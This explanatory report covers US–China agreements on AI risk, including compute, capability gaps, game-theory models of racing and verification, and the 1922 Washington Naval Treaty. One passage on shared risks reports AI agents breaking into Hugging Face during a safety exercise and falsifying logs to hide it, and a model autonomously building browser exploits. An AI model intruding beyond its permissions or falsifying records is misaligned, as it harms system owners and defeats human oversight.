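# US–China agreements on AI risk and on dividing technology between two spheres

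## The two countries and the kinds of agreement in question

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI), and each government treats the other as its main rival in the technology. The United States has restricted sales of advanced computer chips to China since 2022, and China has spent heavily on replacing them. Officials from the two countries met to discuss AI in May 2024, and after a summit between Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of dangerous AI incidents. Some proposals go much further and would have the two countries limit how far and how fast they develop AI, or divide its technology and markets between them. Rivals have made all these kinds of agreement before, over battleships, nuclear weapons and territory, with very mixed results.

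### Frontier AI and compute

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In November 2026 these included Claude Fable 5.2, from the American company Anthropic, and GPT-6 Astra, from its competitor OpenAI. A general-purpose model can write software, answer questions in biology or law and, when its developer gives it the tools, work as an "agent" that carries out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Such models are dual-use, meaning that they serve both civilian and military ends, and the two uses are unusually hard to separate. A country can scrap its battleships and keep its merchant ships, but a model that finds flaws in software for a bank can also find them for an intelligence service.

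Developers train a model by running vast amounts of text and other data through a program that adjusts billions of internal numbers, the model's weights, until its answers improve. Training takes compute, or processing power, which engineers measure in chips or arithmetic operations (FLOP). Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the industry, estimates that OpenAI used about 66 trillion trillion operations on GPT-5, released in August 2025, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3.4 trillion trillion on DeepSeek-V3, released eight months earlier. Epoch marks the first figure as speculative. Answering users' requests also takes compute, so a country's stock of chips affects both what its companies can build and how many people they can serve. Chips are physical goods made in a handful of factories, so governments can control them in a way that they cannot control ideas.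 American export controls, which forbid or license the sale of named goods to named countries or firms, have concentrated on chips.

An AI developer can keep a model's weights private and sell access over the internet, or publish them for anyone to download. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the British government's AI Security Institute, describes the benefits and risks of publishing weights. Users can run an open-weight model privately, adapt it and rely on it not to change, but they can also remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies.

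### Who controls which inputs

American companies, Nvidia above all, design the leading AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the finest circuits, and South Korean firms make most of the specialised memory that sits beside the processor. The United States therefore depends on its allies to control the supply of chips, and a deal with China over chips would affect companies and governments outside both countries. Research by Epoch, reported by Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, found that China is more exposed than the United States to disruptions in the semiconductor supply chain.

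Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in the November *Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Those figures are based on where the chips are located, so they don't reflect remote access, which means renting computing power in another country. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, tried to include this rented compute and estimated that the top American companies have roughly 16 times the AI compute of the Chinese ones (ChinaTalk, *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*).

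China makes its own AI chips, but they are weaker than American ones. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* compares the forthcoming Ascend 950DT from Huawei, China's leading chip designer, with Nvidia's Rubin R200. The Huawei chip performs 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, while the Nvidia chip performs 50 quadrillion and has twice the memory. China produces about twice as much electricity as the United States, and cheap power helps it run less efficient chips. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, argues that this matters less than many in Washington suppose, because a shortage of advanced chips and memory is what limits Chinese developers. Qian also doubts that Chinese researchers are returning home in large numbers. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still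 did in 2025.

China, in turn, dominates the supply of rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in the magnets of electric motors, missiles and precision machinery, including the machinery in chip factories. Several countries mine them, but Chinese plants refine the great majority of the world's supply, and new refineries take years to build. In 2025 Beijing began requiring licences to export several rare earths, which gave it leverage comparable to America's over chips.

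Chinese companies also lead in open-weight models. Mozilla, a non-profit that campaigns for open models, counted the models that developers used most in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace that routes requests to hundreds of models. Eight of the top ten had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of those, as Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports. Heavy use does not necessarily bring income, and closed providers took 96% of the revenue from models on OpenRouter between May and September 2025. But models that are free to download still spread influence, and a technology sphere (a group of countries that rely on one power's chips, models, standards and suppliers) can grow around them.

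### How far Chinese models trail American ones

Most estimates give the gap in months. The researcher takes a new Chinese model, finds when the best American models first performed as well, and counts the time between. The answer depends heavily on which tests the researcher uses.

The longest data series on general ability is Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. Every model at the top of the index since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. The newest models in that comparison date from December 2025. In April 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on its own suite of benchmarks and put it about eight months behind the frontier. A separate Epoch calculation gives an average lag of four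 months since January 2026, but it compares open-weight models with closed ones, regardless of country. Because the strongest open models of the year were mostly Chinese, this result suggests that the gap between the two countries may be narrower than the long-run average.

The British institute, UK AISI, measures a narrower ability, attacking computer systems. It gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, and also had them attack simulated company networks, which takes dozens of steps. GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched an American model four months older on the short tasks and one nearly seven months older in the networks. Open-weight models like it had lagged by six to ten months for most of 2025, so the gap had shrunk. UK AISI warned against assuming the trend would continue, because two American models had made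 exceptional jumps in April 2026 that no open model had yet matched.

That caution looks justified. In July the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that it reached step 17 of a 32-step network attack on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target in tests on 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, whereas the best American models did so for an average of 20. The tests were preliminary and used a small set of benchmarks. A later Epoch estimate, in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, concerns Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, and also covers only cyber ability.

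Other comparisons measure the gap in scores instead of time, and their results have varied widely. In April 2026 Caixin Global (2026) reported that Stanford University's AI Index had found the top American and Chinese models only 2.7% apart. In October Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks models, rebuilt its own index so that 60% of it comes from tests whose questions or answers are private. The gap between the best closed model and the best open-weight model went from 3 points to 12. One explanation is that developers of open models had tuned them to the public tests, but the company also replaced or revised five of the nine tests, so the jump is not proof of this. By late November, Tom's Hardware reported, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the index and the leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47.

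All of these figures are based on models that outsiders can test. American companies often hold their best models back for months, while there is evidence that Chinese companies rush theirs out, so ChinaTalk adds two months to the American lead. According to the same article, the Institute for Progress estimates that the American advantage in compute alone should produce a lead of about 13 months, and Chinese companies recover perhaps half of that through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The evidence for that fraction is scarce. If it is roughly right, the lead depends partly on how well American companies guard their models, and slower American progress would leave Chinese developers with less to copy.

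The 2026 estimates put China roughly four to eight months behind the United States in AI, with signs that the gap was widening towards the end of the year. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, said after the September summit that China remains close enough to believe it can catch up, which he thinks complicates any talks on cooperation. VOA, the American state broadcaster, carried his remarks.

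### Risks that both countries face

Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, gives a Chinese view of what the two governments have to discuss. Xiao Qian is deputy director of a security institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Xiao uses the risk categories of the International AI Safety Report: misuse by non-state actors, malfunction of advanced systems, and systemic risks such as job losses. Each government can address much of the third category at home, but the first two cross borders more readily. Xiao adds the danger that an AI failure could set off a crisis between the two states.

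Misuse by criminals and terrorists is the most concrete of these. Bogaart and colleagues describe an experiment in which Epoch gave GLM-5.3 the published security fixes for the Firefox browser. Without human input, the model worked backwards from the fixes to build web pages that could read files off a visitor's computer if the visitor's Firefox had not yet received them. It did this for six versions of the browser at about $1,000 each. GLM-5.3 is a Chinese model with open weights, so a criminal can run the same attack against a hospital in Chengdu as easily as one in Chicago. Xiao considers misuse by criminals and terrorists the most promising area for early cooperation, and also names biological misuse as a place to start.

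Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot promptly stop. Before 2026, it was largely confined to arguments and laboratory tests. During what was supposed to be a safety exercise in July 2026, nearly 700 agents running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Defenders contained the intrusion with help from a Z.ai model, which Xiao takes as evidence that each country may need the other when a system fails.

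Military escalation could begin with a much smaller failure. In the sequence Xiao describes, an AI system issues a false warning, misidentifies a target or carries out a cyber operation that nobody ordered. The other government sees what looks like a deliberate hostile act, has little time to check whether it was an accident, and retaliates. This could happen even if neither side wants a war, and distrust makes it more likely.

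### Four kinds of agreement

Agreements on such risks differ greatly in how much each side gives up. The least demanding are confidence-building measures, such as hotlines and notifications, which lower the risk that one side misreads the other without limiting either side's capabilities. One example is the incident channel of September 2026, which would let one government tell the other that a runaway agent was an accident.

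A rule of conduct forbids certain acts but lets each side keep the means of committing them. In September 2015, Xi and President Barack Obama pledged that neither government would conduct or knowingly support cyber theft of trade secrets for commercial advantage. Both governments kept their hackers, and the pledge did not cover ordinary espionage.

A limit on capability caps what each party may possess or build. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of capital ships each and Japan 315,000. An AI agreement of this kind might cap the compute a developer may use to train a single model.

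A division of markets or territory assigns each party an area and keeps the other out. In 1907, Britain and Russia divided Persia this way, with Russia taking the north as its zone and Britain the south-east. Each promised not to seek railway, banking or telegraph concessions in the other's zone. The Persian government took no part in the agreement. Dividing AI into American and Chinese technology spheres would likewise make choices for third countries. It would also face a difficulty that railways did not pose, because people in one sphere could download open-weight models from the other.

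The harm from cheating depends on the kind of agreement. If one government neglects a hotline, the other is little worse off than before the agreement, but a government that secretly builds past an agreed limit may gain a lead that the other cannot close. Limits on capability therefore depend most on verification, the means by which one party checks that another is keeping an agreement.

Comparing a treaty on battleships with a channel for AI incidents requires putting the same questions to both:

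- **Aims.** What did each side want, including anything it did not admit in public?
- **Terms.** What did the text oblige the parties to do, for how long, and what did it leave out?
- **Checking.** How could each side find out whether the other complied?
- **Outcome.** Did the parties keep to the terms, and did the agreement change what they did, or had they already decided to do it?

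## Incentives to cooperate and to race

What a government wants from an agreement depends on what it expects to happen without one. Two governments can believe that an AI race is dangerous and still race, if each fears losing more than it fears an accident. Researchers can work out when this happens using game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. They have applied it to AI since at least 2013, and they disagree about which game the United States and China are playing.

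### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

The prisoner's dilemma began in the 1950s at RAND, an American research institute, according to its newsletter *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). Police hold two partners in crime, and each can stay silent or betray the other. Betrayal brings a shorter sentence whatever the other does. So both betray, and both serve longer than if both had stayed silent. A promise beforehand doesn't help, because each would gain by breaking it.

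In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only if both stay at their posts, but either can leave and catch a hare alone. A share of the stag is worth more than a hare, so a hunter who expects the other to stay will stay, and one who expects the other to leave will leave too. Both staying and both leaving are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither player can do better by changing only their own choice. The prisoner's dilemma has only one equilibrium, mutual betrayal. Some writers on AI call the stag hunt a trust dilemma.

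An agreement must do more in a prisoner's dilemma, where it has to leave a side that cheats worse off than if it had complied. In a stag hunt, neither side wants to cheat if the other complies, so the agreement only has to give each side confidence that the other is complying.

### A worked example

Suppose two countries each decide whether to race for the most powerful AI or hold back, with payoffs chosen only for illustration. Winning is worth 10 and losing 0, and if both race, each is equally likely to win. If both hold back, each gets 5. A disaster subtracts 20 from each country's payoff, whoever caused it. The probability of a disaster is q if one country races and p if both do.

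A country that races alone wins unless disaster strikes, so on average it gets 10(1 − q) − 20q, while the country that holds back gets −20q. If both race, each gets 5(1 − p) − 20p. The table shows one country's average payoff at two levels of risk.

| Risk of disaster | Own choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower (q = 10%, p = 15%) | Hold back | 5 | −2 |
| Lower (q = 10%, p = 15%) | Race | 7 | 1.25 |
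| Higher (q = 20%, p = 25%) | Hold back | 5 | −4 |
| Higher (q = 20%, p = 25%) | Race | 4 | −1.25 |

At the lower risk, a country does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 7 rather than 5 if the rival holds back, and 1.25 rather than −2 if the rival races. Yet both countries are better off if both hold back (5 each) than if both race (1.25 each), so this is a prisoner's dilemma. At the higher risk, each country does best by doing what its rival does, holding back if the rival holds back (5 rather than 4) and racing if it races (−1.25 rather than −4), which makes this a stag hunt. With these payoffs, racing against a rival that holds back becomes worse than holding back once q passes one in six.

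Inspection can save a bargain even in the prisoner's dilemma. A side that cheats gets 7 if it escapes notice, but only 1.25 if it is caught early and both sides then race. When the chance of early detection exceeds about 35%, cheating yields less on average than the 5 that honest restraint would bring. Inspection can therefore be far from perfect if it works early, but the required chance of detection is higher if the cheating side already has a lead when it is caught.

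Cooperating in the stag hunt also takes a good deal of trust. In this example, a country loses more by holding back when its rival races (−4 instead of −1.25) than by racing when its rival holds back (4 instead of 5). It should therefore hold back only if it is at least 73% sure that its rival will.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) sets out the same choice in general form. Each side's payoff is a if both hold back, b if only it holds back, c if only it races, and d if both race. If t is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back is rational when ta + (1 − t)b is greater than tc + (1 − t)d. Cooperation therefore becomes more likely when t, a or b rises, or when c or d falls. Inspection, for instance, lowers the gain from cheating, which also gives each side more reason to trust the other.

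Askell and colleagues wrote about AI companies, not states. They suggest that drug makers avoid a race to the bottom on safety because regulation, liability law and market pressure make unsafe products expensive. But no regulator or court has authority over both Washington and Beijing. They also warn that AI companies might compete indefinitely to stay ahead, in which case a single prize of 10 describes the stakes poorly.

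### How competition reduces safety

In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the risk of disaster comes from the competition itself, whereas the worked example takes it as given. Several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e measures enmity between teams, so at e = 1 a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

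Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that giving teams more information about capabilities can increase the risk of disaster. Take two teams with µ = 2 and enmity e = 1. Their formulas give no risk if no team knows any capability, including its own, 33% if each team knows only its own, and 42% if everyone knows everything. With full information, the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows, which is little when the second team is close. Halving the enmity lowers the 42% risk to 23%. More competitors usually raise the risk. With five teams instead of two, the risk without any information rises from zero to 60%.

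Much of this depends on assuming that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, instead modelled a contest that involves luck. A state's chance of winning is 1/(1 + exp(−m × lead)), where its lead is its score minus its rival's and m measures how decisive a small lead is. With m = 1, a lead of 0.1 wins 52% of the time, which is hardly worth cutting safety for. With m = 10, it wins 73% of the time. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, and that public knowledge of both sides' capabilities raises the risk only when the race is very decisive. Otherwise it lowers the risk, because states that learn they are far apart compete less.

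They illustrate this with the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had four. The example only partly fits the model, because the United States did most of its building after discovering its mistake, and had more than 1,000 such missiles by 1965.

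China and the United States are closer to the case of public information than the superpowers were in 1957, because outsiders can test released models and so both governments know roughly how large the gap is. In these models of racing, the danger of such openness depends on how much a lead of a few months is worth. If a rival can copy most advances within the year, m is low and neither side gains much by skimping on safety. If the leader could use its AI to build better AI and gain a permanent lead, m is high, and a small gap that both sides can see is the worst situation.

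The country behind must also decide how much risk to take in catching up. In the model of *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that is only moderately hostile does not use a risky technology until it has caught up with the leader. *The IAEA Solution* considers a bargain in which the laggard gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. This bargain can hold without outside enforcement, but when the rewards for being first are high, it works only if the laggard is neither too far behind the leader nor too close to it.

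### Whether winning is worth the risk

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds people at almost every mental task. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a looser term for AI that can match people across most kinds of work. In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) says the case for such a race needs two assumptions: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first. The paper argues against racing even if both assumptions hold.

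If both assumptions are true, Katzke and Futerman argue, a race threatens even the country that leads it. A nuclear power that expects to lose its deterrent has reason to attack data centres and chip factories before its rival finishes, perhaps with cyber or conventional weapons, hoping to keep the war small. (*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) makes the related argument that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.) An AI that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten its owner's survival if it escaped control. If it stayed under control, the few people in charge of it would have overwhelming power over their fellow citizens, which in the United States would probably undo the democracy the project was meant to defend.

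Katzke and Futerman conclude that both governments should prefer mutual restraint to racing alone, which makes their situation a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side and a mutual race is worth 1. If only one side races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine (about 11%) chance that its rival will too, compared with 73% in the worked example above. The two therefore think even weak verification would be enough. But they chose the numbers to illustrate the structure of the game, and the threshold is low because they assume that racing alone is worth little more than losing, which many supporters of a race would dispute.

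The argument also has little force against people who don't accept its assumptions. Katzke and Futerman themselves say that the dominant view in Washington in 2024 was that the US should keep a general technological lead, which does not require a race to superintelligence. They also give an example in which a rational government would build superintelligence. If the government sees a 10% risk of losing control of it, but a 20% chance that China will build it if the government doesn't, building looks safer.

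Researchers at RAND have explored both possibilities. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon) is named after the less hopeful game. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) extends a series of game models to include shared catastrophic risks and finds that these risks could create conditions for cooperation.

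*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) combines the different games in a single model, in which a leader and a laggard each choose whether to race or to pause. The model assumes that racing carries a 15% chance of catastrophe, based on surveys of AI researchers. The outcome depends mainly on how bad the catastrophe would be compared with the value of winning. If it is not bad enough to deter them, both race, especially when they are nearly level. If it is very bad, each pauses regardless of what the other does. Between these extremes, the game is sometimes a stag hunt, and sometimes the leader pauses while the laggard races on because it sees a chance to overtake.

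American opponents of a pause have that last possibility in mind, since the United States is the leader. Roussel and colleagues accept that the conditions for a stable pause look limited now, but they think these are becoming more favourable as fear of losing control grows, and cite open letters and polls as evidence. Their preprint has not been peer reviewed. Two of them work for the Future of Life Institute, which published a call in October 2025 to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely.

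### Why rivals seldom let each other inspect

Rivals rarely inspect each other closely enough to make cheating hopeless, even if detection could hold an agreement together. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) attributes this to a trade-off between transparency and security: inspection thorough enough to reveal cheating may also expose secrets that an enemy can use.

In the model, one state can arm in secret while another tries to find out. The first state can stay closed, leaving its rival to rely on spies and satellites, or open itself to inspection. A deal holds only if detection is likely enough to deter cheating, as it is at 35% in the worked example, and if inspectors don't learn so much that their own government would rather attack or build up its forces than keep the deal. If no level of openness meets both conditions, the two sides arm, even though both would be better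 off with an agreement.

Coe and Vaynman conclude that if inspection revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. The state could allow more inspection until its rival was satisfied.

The worked example shows how the trade-off can spoil a deal. At the lower level of risk, if inspectors have a 50% chance of catching a cheat early, the average payoff from cheating is 4.13. Complying gives 5, so both countries keep the bargain. But if one country learns much more from its inspections than the other does, and would win three out of four races that followed, the inspections raise its payoff from cheating to 5.19, and it does better by cheating.

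Iraq is the clearest of their historical cases. Saddam Hussein's government had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to overthrow it. The inspections that did take place never reassured other governments, which contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, the great powers limited the building of large warships, which spies could count, but failed to limit armies or air forces. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each superpower could monitor from outside.

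These cases show that the trade-off was often present, but it is harder to show that it was the main obstacle. Earlier scholars put more weight on domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic hawks object to agreements largely because the available inspections are too weak to satisfy them. In a 2026 book, Vaynman gives domestic politics a role of its own and argues that the uncertainty caused by a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible.

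AI looks like a hard case by these standards. The trade-off is worst for things that are small, spread over many sites and hard to tell from civilian goods, and Coe and Vaynman name cyber weapons as harder to limit than warships. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how far dual-use technology makes cooperation difficult. Katzke and Futerman take two tests from this work: whether outsiders can distinguish military use from civilian use, and how deeply the technology is built into the economy and the armed forces. General-purpose AI does badly on both. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would do better because it would need huge data centres that satellites can see, but they admit that this would change if developers could spread training over many sites.

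Satellite images can show where a data centre is, but not what is running in it. Inspectors inside might get close to the weights of a leading model, and engineers have yet to show that they can check a centre's work without exposing such secrets. American companies have more know-how to lose because the United States is ahead, while inspectors in China could learn more about matters unrelated to AI because China is the more closed country.

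### What Washington and Beijing say they want

The models do not specify how each government weighs winning, restraint and disaster. Public statements give some indication, but a government that hopes to bargain has reasons not to be frank.

The White House titled its July 2025 AI strategy *Winning the Race*. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump said that the United States was proud to lead the world in superintelligence and opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of it, VOA reported. He called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had some bad elements and needed watching. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, wrote the same month that Congress should pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

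At the Shenzhen meeting, Xi called on the two countries to coordinate against AI security risks and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), which relied on the Chinese foreign ministry's account. In July he had argued for shared international rules and technical standards. The ministry said Trump also called for cooperation on superintelligence, but it did not describe any mechanism the two had agreed on.

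These positions are less opposed than they sound. Trump rejected global regulation, but that does not rule out a hotline or a rule of conduct between two governments. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, though no written statement from the talks mentions it. Xi asked for coordination on safety but did not offer to slow Chinese development. His appeals may be sincere, but the country that is behind also has the most to gain from rules that restrain the one ahead, and the country ahead has a matching reason to refuse them.

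In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (2026), Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University suggests that the two countries think of themselves as "co-risk bearers" as well as competitors. Sun's list of shared risks, like Xiao Qian's, includes loss of control and the use of AI by terrorists. Sun expects little transparency soon on nuclear weapons and other strategic forces, and recommends building on existing principles there while the two sides cooperate more fully on civilian risks. Coe and Vaynman's theory would also predict that cooperation on civilian risks comes first, since those exchanges expose few military secrets.

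### Whether China is racing

American arguments against restraint usually assume that China is racing to build AGI or superintelligence and would continue if the United States paused. According to Roussel and colleagues, the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argues that an American pause would give China an enormous advantage. As evidence, the institute cites Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, whose chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment.

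Official Chinese plans suggest a goal other than winning a race to the most advanced AI. A 2017 national plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, but the "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 focuses on use. It set a target of more than 70% uptake for AI agents and smart devices by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. A government with this aim wants AI in factories, hospitals and public offices, where a model slightly behind the best is usually good enough. Some Western researchers also doubt that there is a race. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites, titled a book chapter on the subject "The most dangerous fiction".

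The two accounts are partly about different actors. Wu spoke for a company, and a company can pursue superintelligence while its government concentrates on adoption. The government could change course, though, and its current behaviour is weak evidence of what it would do with more chips. China might emphasise wide use because it prefers that approach, or because it has too little compute for anything else. It would be stronger evidence of a state-led race if Beijing concentrated scarce chips in one large project at the expense of ordinary users.

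The answer affects which side would need closer monitoring under an agreement. At the lower level of risk in the worked example, China might value winning at 6 instead of 10 because it cares more about using AI than about being first. Racing while the United States held back would then bring China 3.4, less than the 5 from shared restraint, so it would keep an agreement as long as it trusted the United States to do the same. The United States, which still values winning at 10, would do better by racing, whatever China did. China would expect this and race as well. On these assumptions, the agreement would fail unless China could detect American cheating, though most American discussion of verification is about catching China.

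## The Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 to 1936

In February 1922 the United States, Britain and Japan, which had been competing to build battleships, agreed to stop by signing the Washington Naval Treaty with France and Italy. The treaty capped each country's largest warships and froze the building of naval bases across much of the Pacific, so it limited a capability and, in effect, divided a region. It lasted until the end of 1936.

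### The building race after 1918

Capital ships, meaning battleships and faster, less heavily armoured battle cruisers, were the most powerful weapons of their day. *The Washington Naval Treaty* (Somogyi and Blanton, 2022) states that President Woodrow Wilson's 1919 programme would have added more than 50 major warships to the US Navy, enough to surpass the British fleet. Japan was pursuing an "eight-eight" fleet of eight battleships and eight large cruisers, none more than eight years old. Japan's naval budget rose nearly fivefold between 1917 and 1921.

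None of the three governments wanted to pay for such a race. The First World War had drained Britain's finances, and from 1919 its armed forces had to assume in their budgets that no great war would come for ten years. American voters, in the middle of a recession, wanted lower spending. Even Katō Tomosaburō, the Japanese navy minister who had designed the eight-eight plan, said there was no chance of building it and that he wanted to scrap it. Costlow, a former Pentagon official who is sceptical of arms control, concludes that the treaty mostly ratified decisions the governments had already made. He adds that Britain and Japan also feared losing a race, because American shipyards could outbuild them both if Congress ever provided the money.

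US Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes surprised the Washington conference at its opening in November 1921 by offering to scrap 30 American capital ships, half of them still under construction. In return, Britain would scrap 23 and Japan would give up 25, eight of which existed only as plans. These figures come from Michael Krepon's *Naval Treaties* (Arms Control Wonk, 2012), which also lists the tonnage each country eventually gave up.

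### The terms

| Tons | United States | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on capital ships | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 |
| Cap on aircraft carriers | 135,000 | 135,000 | 81,000 |
| Capital ships given up | 771,000 | 591,000 | 415,000 |

Both caps followed the ratio 5:5:3. France and Italy accepted 175,000 tons of capital ships each. The treaty text in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922) limited new capital ships to 35,000 tons and their guns to 16 inches. With a few exceptions, no party could start building a capital ship for ten years. Any party could end the treaty with two years' notice, but no earlier than December 1936.

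In Article XIX, the United States promised not to add fortifications or naval facilities in the Philippines, Guam or the Aleutians, though Hawaii was exempt. Britain made the same promise for Hong Kong and its Pacific islands east of 110° east longitude, which left it free to build a base at Singapore. Japan made it for Formosa (now Taiwan) and several island chains, but not for its main islands.

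These rules left each power stronger in its own waters. The historian Arthur Tiedemann, whom Krepon quotes, judged that Japan's smaller fleet probably could not invade the eastern Pacific, while the lack of strong bases made it extremely difficult for the United States to operate in the western Pacific. He thought this gave Japan "unchallengeable control in East Asian waters". The limits on ships and bases had much the same effect as assigning those waters to Japan, though no article of the treaty did so.

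### How American codebreakers learned Japan's lowest ratio

Japan's delegates had asked for 70% of American strength, not 60%. In capital ships, the difference was 52,500 tons, or one and a half battleships of the largest permitted size. Japanese planners thought this difference could decide a war, because they assumed that a fleet crossing the Pacific to attack needed to be at least 1.5 times as strong as the defenders. The American fleet would be 1.43 times the size of Japan's at 70% and 1.67 times at 60%.

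Herbert Yardley's Cipher Bureau, a codebreaking office that the State Department and the army funded, read the telegrams between Tokyo and its delegation. According to the US National Security Agency, the bureau learned that Japan would settle for less than its negotiators were asking. Hughes could therefore refuse to compromise. Katō consulted the navy's leaders in Tokyo, who replied that they considered 70% essential but that the conference had to succeed, since Japan could not build as many ships as the United States in an arms race.

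That reply suggests that Japan might have given way even if Hughes had known nothing. The historian John Ferris, writing in the United States Cryptologic History series, points out that both larger powers demanded 5:5:3 from strong positions and that the *New York Times* had guessed Japan's limit. He also thinks the treaty helped Japan at sea more than it helped either of the others, because Japan would have fallen much further behind in an open race. Katō made the same argument at home, saying that the ratio would limit two countries that could otherwise outbuild Japan.

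The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* describes the American and British pledge not to build up their Pacific islands as compensation for Japan's lower rank. Japan also kept the new battleship *Mutsu*, which Hughes had wanted scrapped. To preserve the balance, the United States finished two more ships and Britain built two new ones.

### Checking without inspectors

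The treaty had no inspection clause. But a battleship took years to build, in one of a few large shipyards, and looked nothing like a cargo ship, so naval attachés, the officers posted to embassies, could follow most of the work. American naval intelligence compiled figures on foreign budgets, building programmes and existing ships for the conference, according to Munson. In Tokyo, the attachés relied heavily on newspapers and the Japanese navy's own professional journals, according to CIMSEC, a maritime security think tank.

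The parties also had to notify one another when they began a replacement ship and give its dimensions and tonnage. For ships scrapped at the outset, the owner had six months from the treaty taking effect to remove the guns, ammunition and other fighting equipment, then another year to sink the ship, break it up or convert it into a target. The US Navy struck the unfinished battleship *Washington* from its list two days after the signing and sank it as a target in November 1924.

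Observers could count ships far more easily than they could determine their weight. Ferris reports that Japan's modern heavy cruisers were about 33% heavier than its navy admitted, a difference of 35,000 tons across the fleet. He attributes this to either cheating or inexperience in design. Neither the British and American negotiators nor Japan's own civilian leaders knew about the extra weight.

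### Competition moves to cruisers

The treaty limited cruisers, the next size of warship down, to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but did not limit their number. Navies soon built cruisers up to the size limit. Japan designed heavy cruisers as substitutes for the battleships it could not have, and the naval historian Sadao Asada, cited by Costlow, judged them faster and more heavily gunned than American ones. Britain also built many, but Congress paid for few, so by Ferris's estimate the real ratio between Britain, the United States and Japan moved towards 5:4:3.

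The limits also pushed navies towards aircraft carriers. The treaty capped carriers too, but no country was close to its cap, and each could convert two capital ships it would otherwise have had to scrap. The American carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* began as battle cruisers, as did Japan's *Akagi*. The treaty encouraged its members to gain experience with the type of ship that would overtake the battleship in the Second World War.

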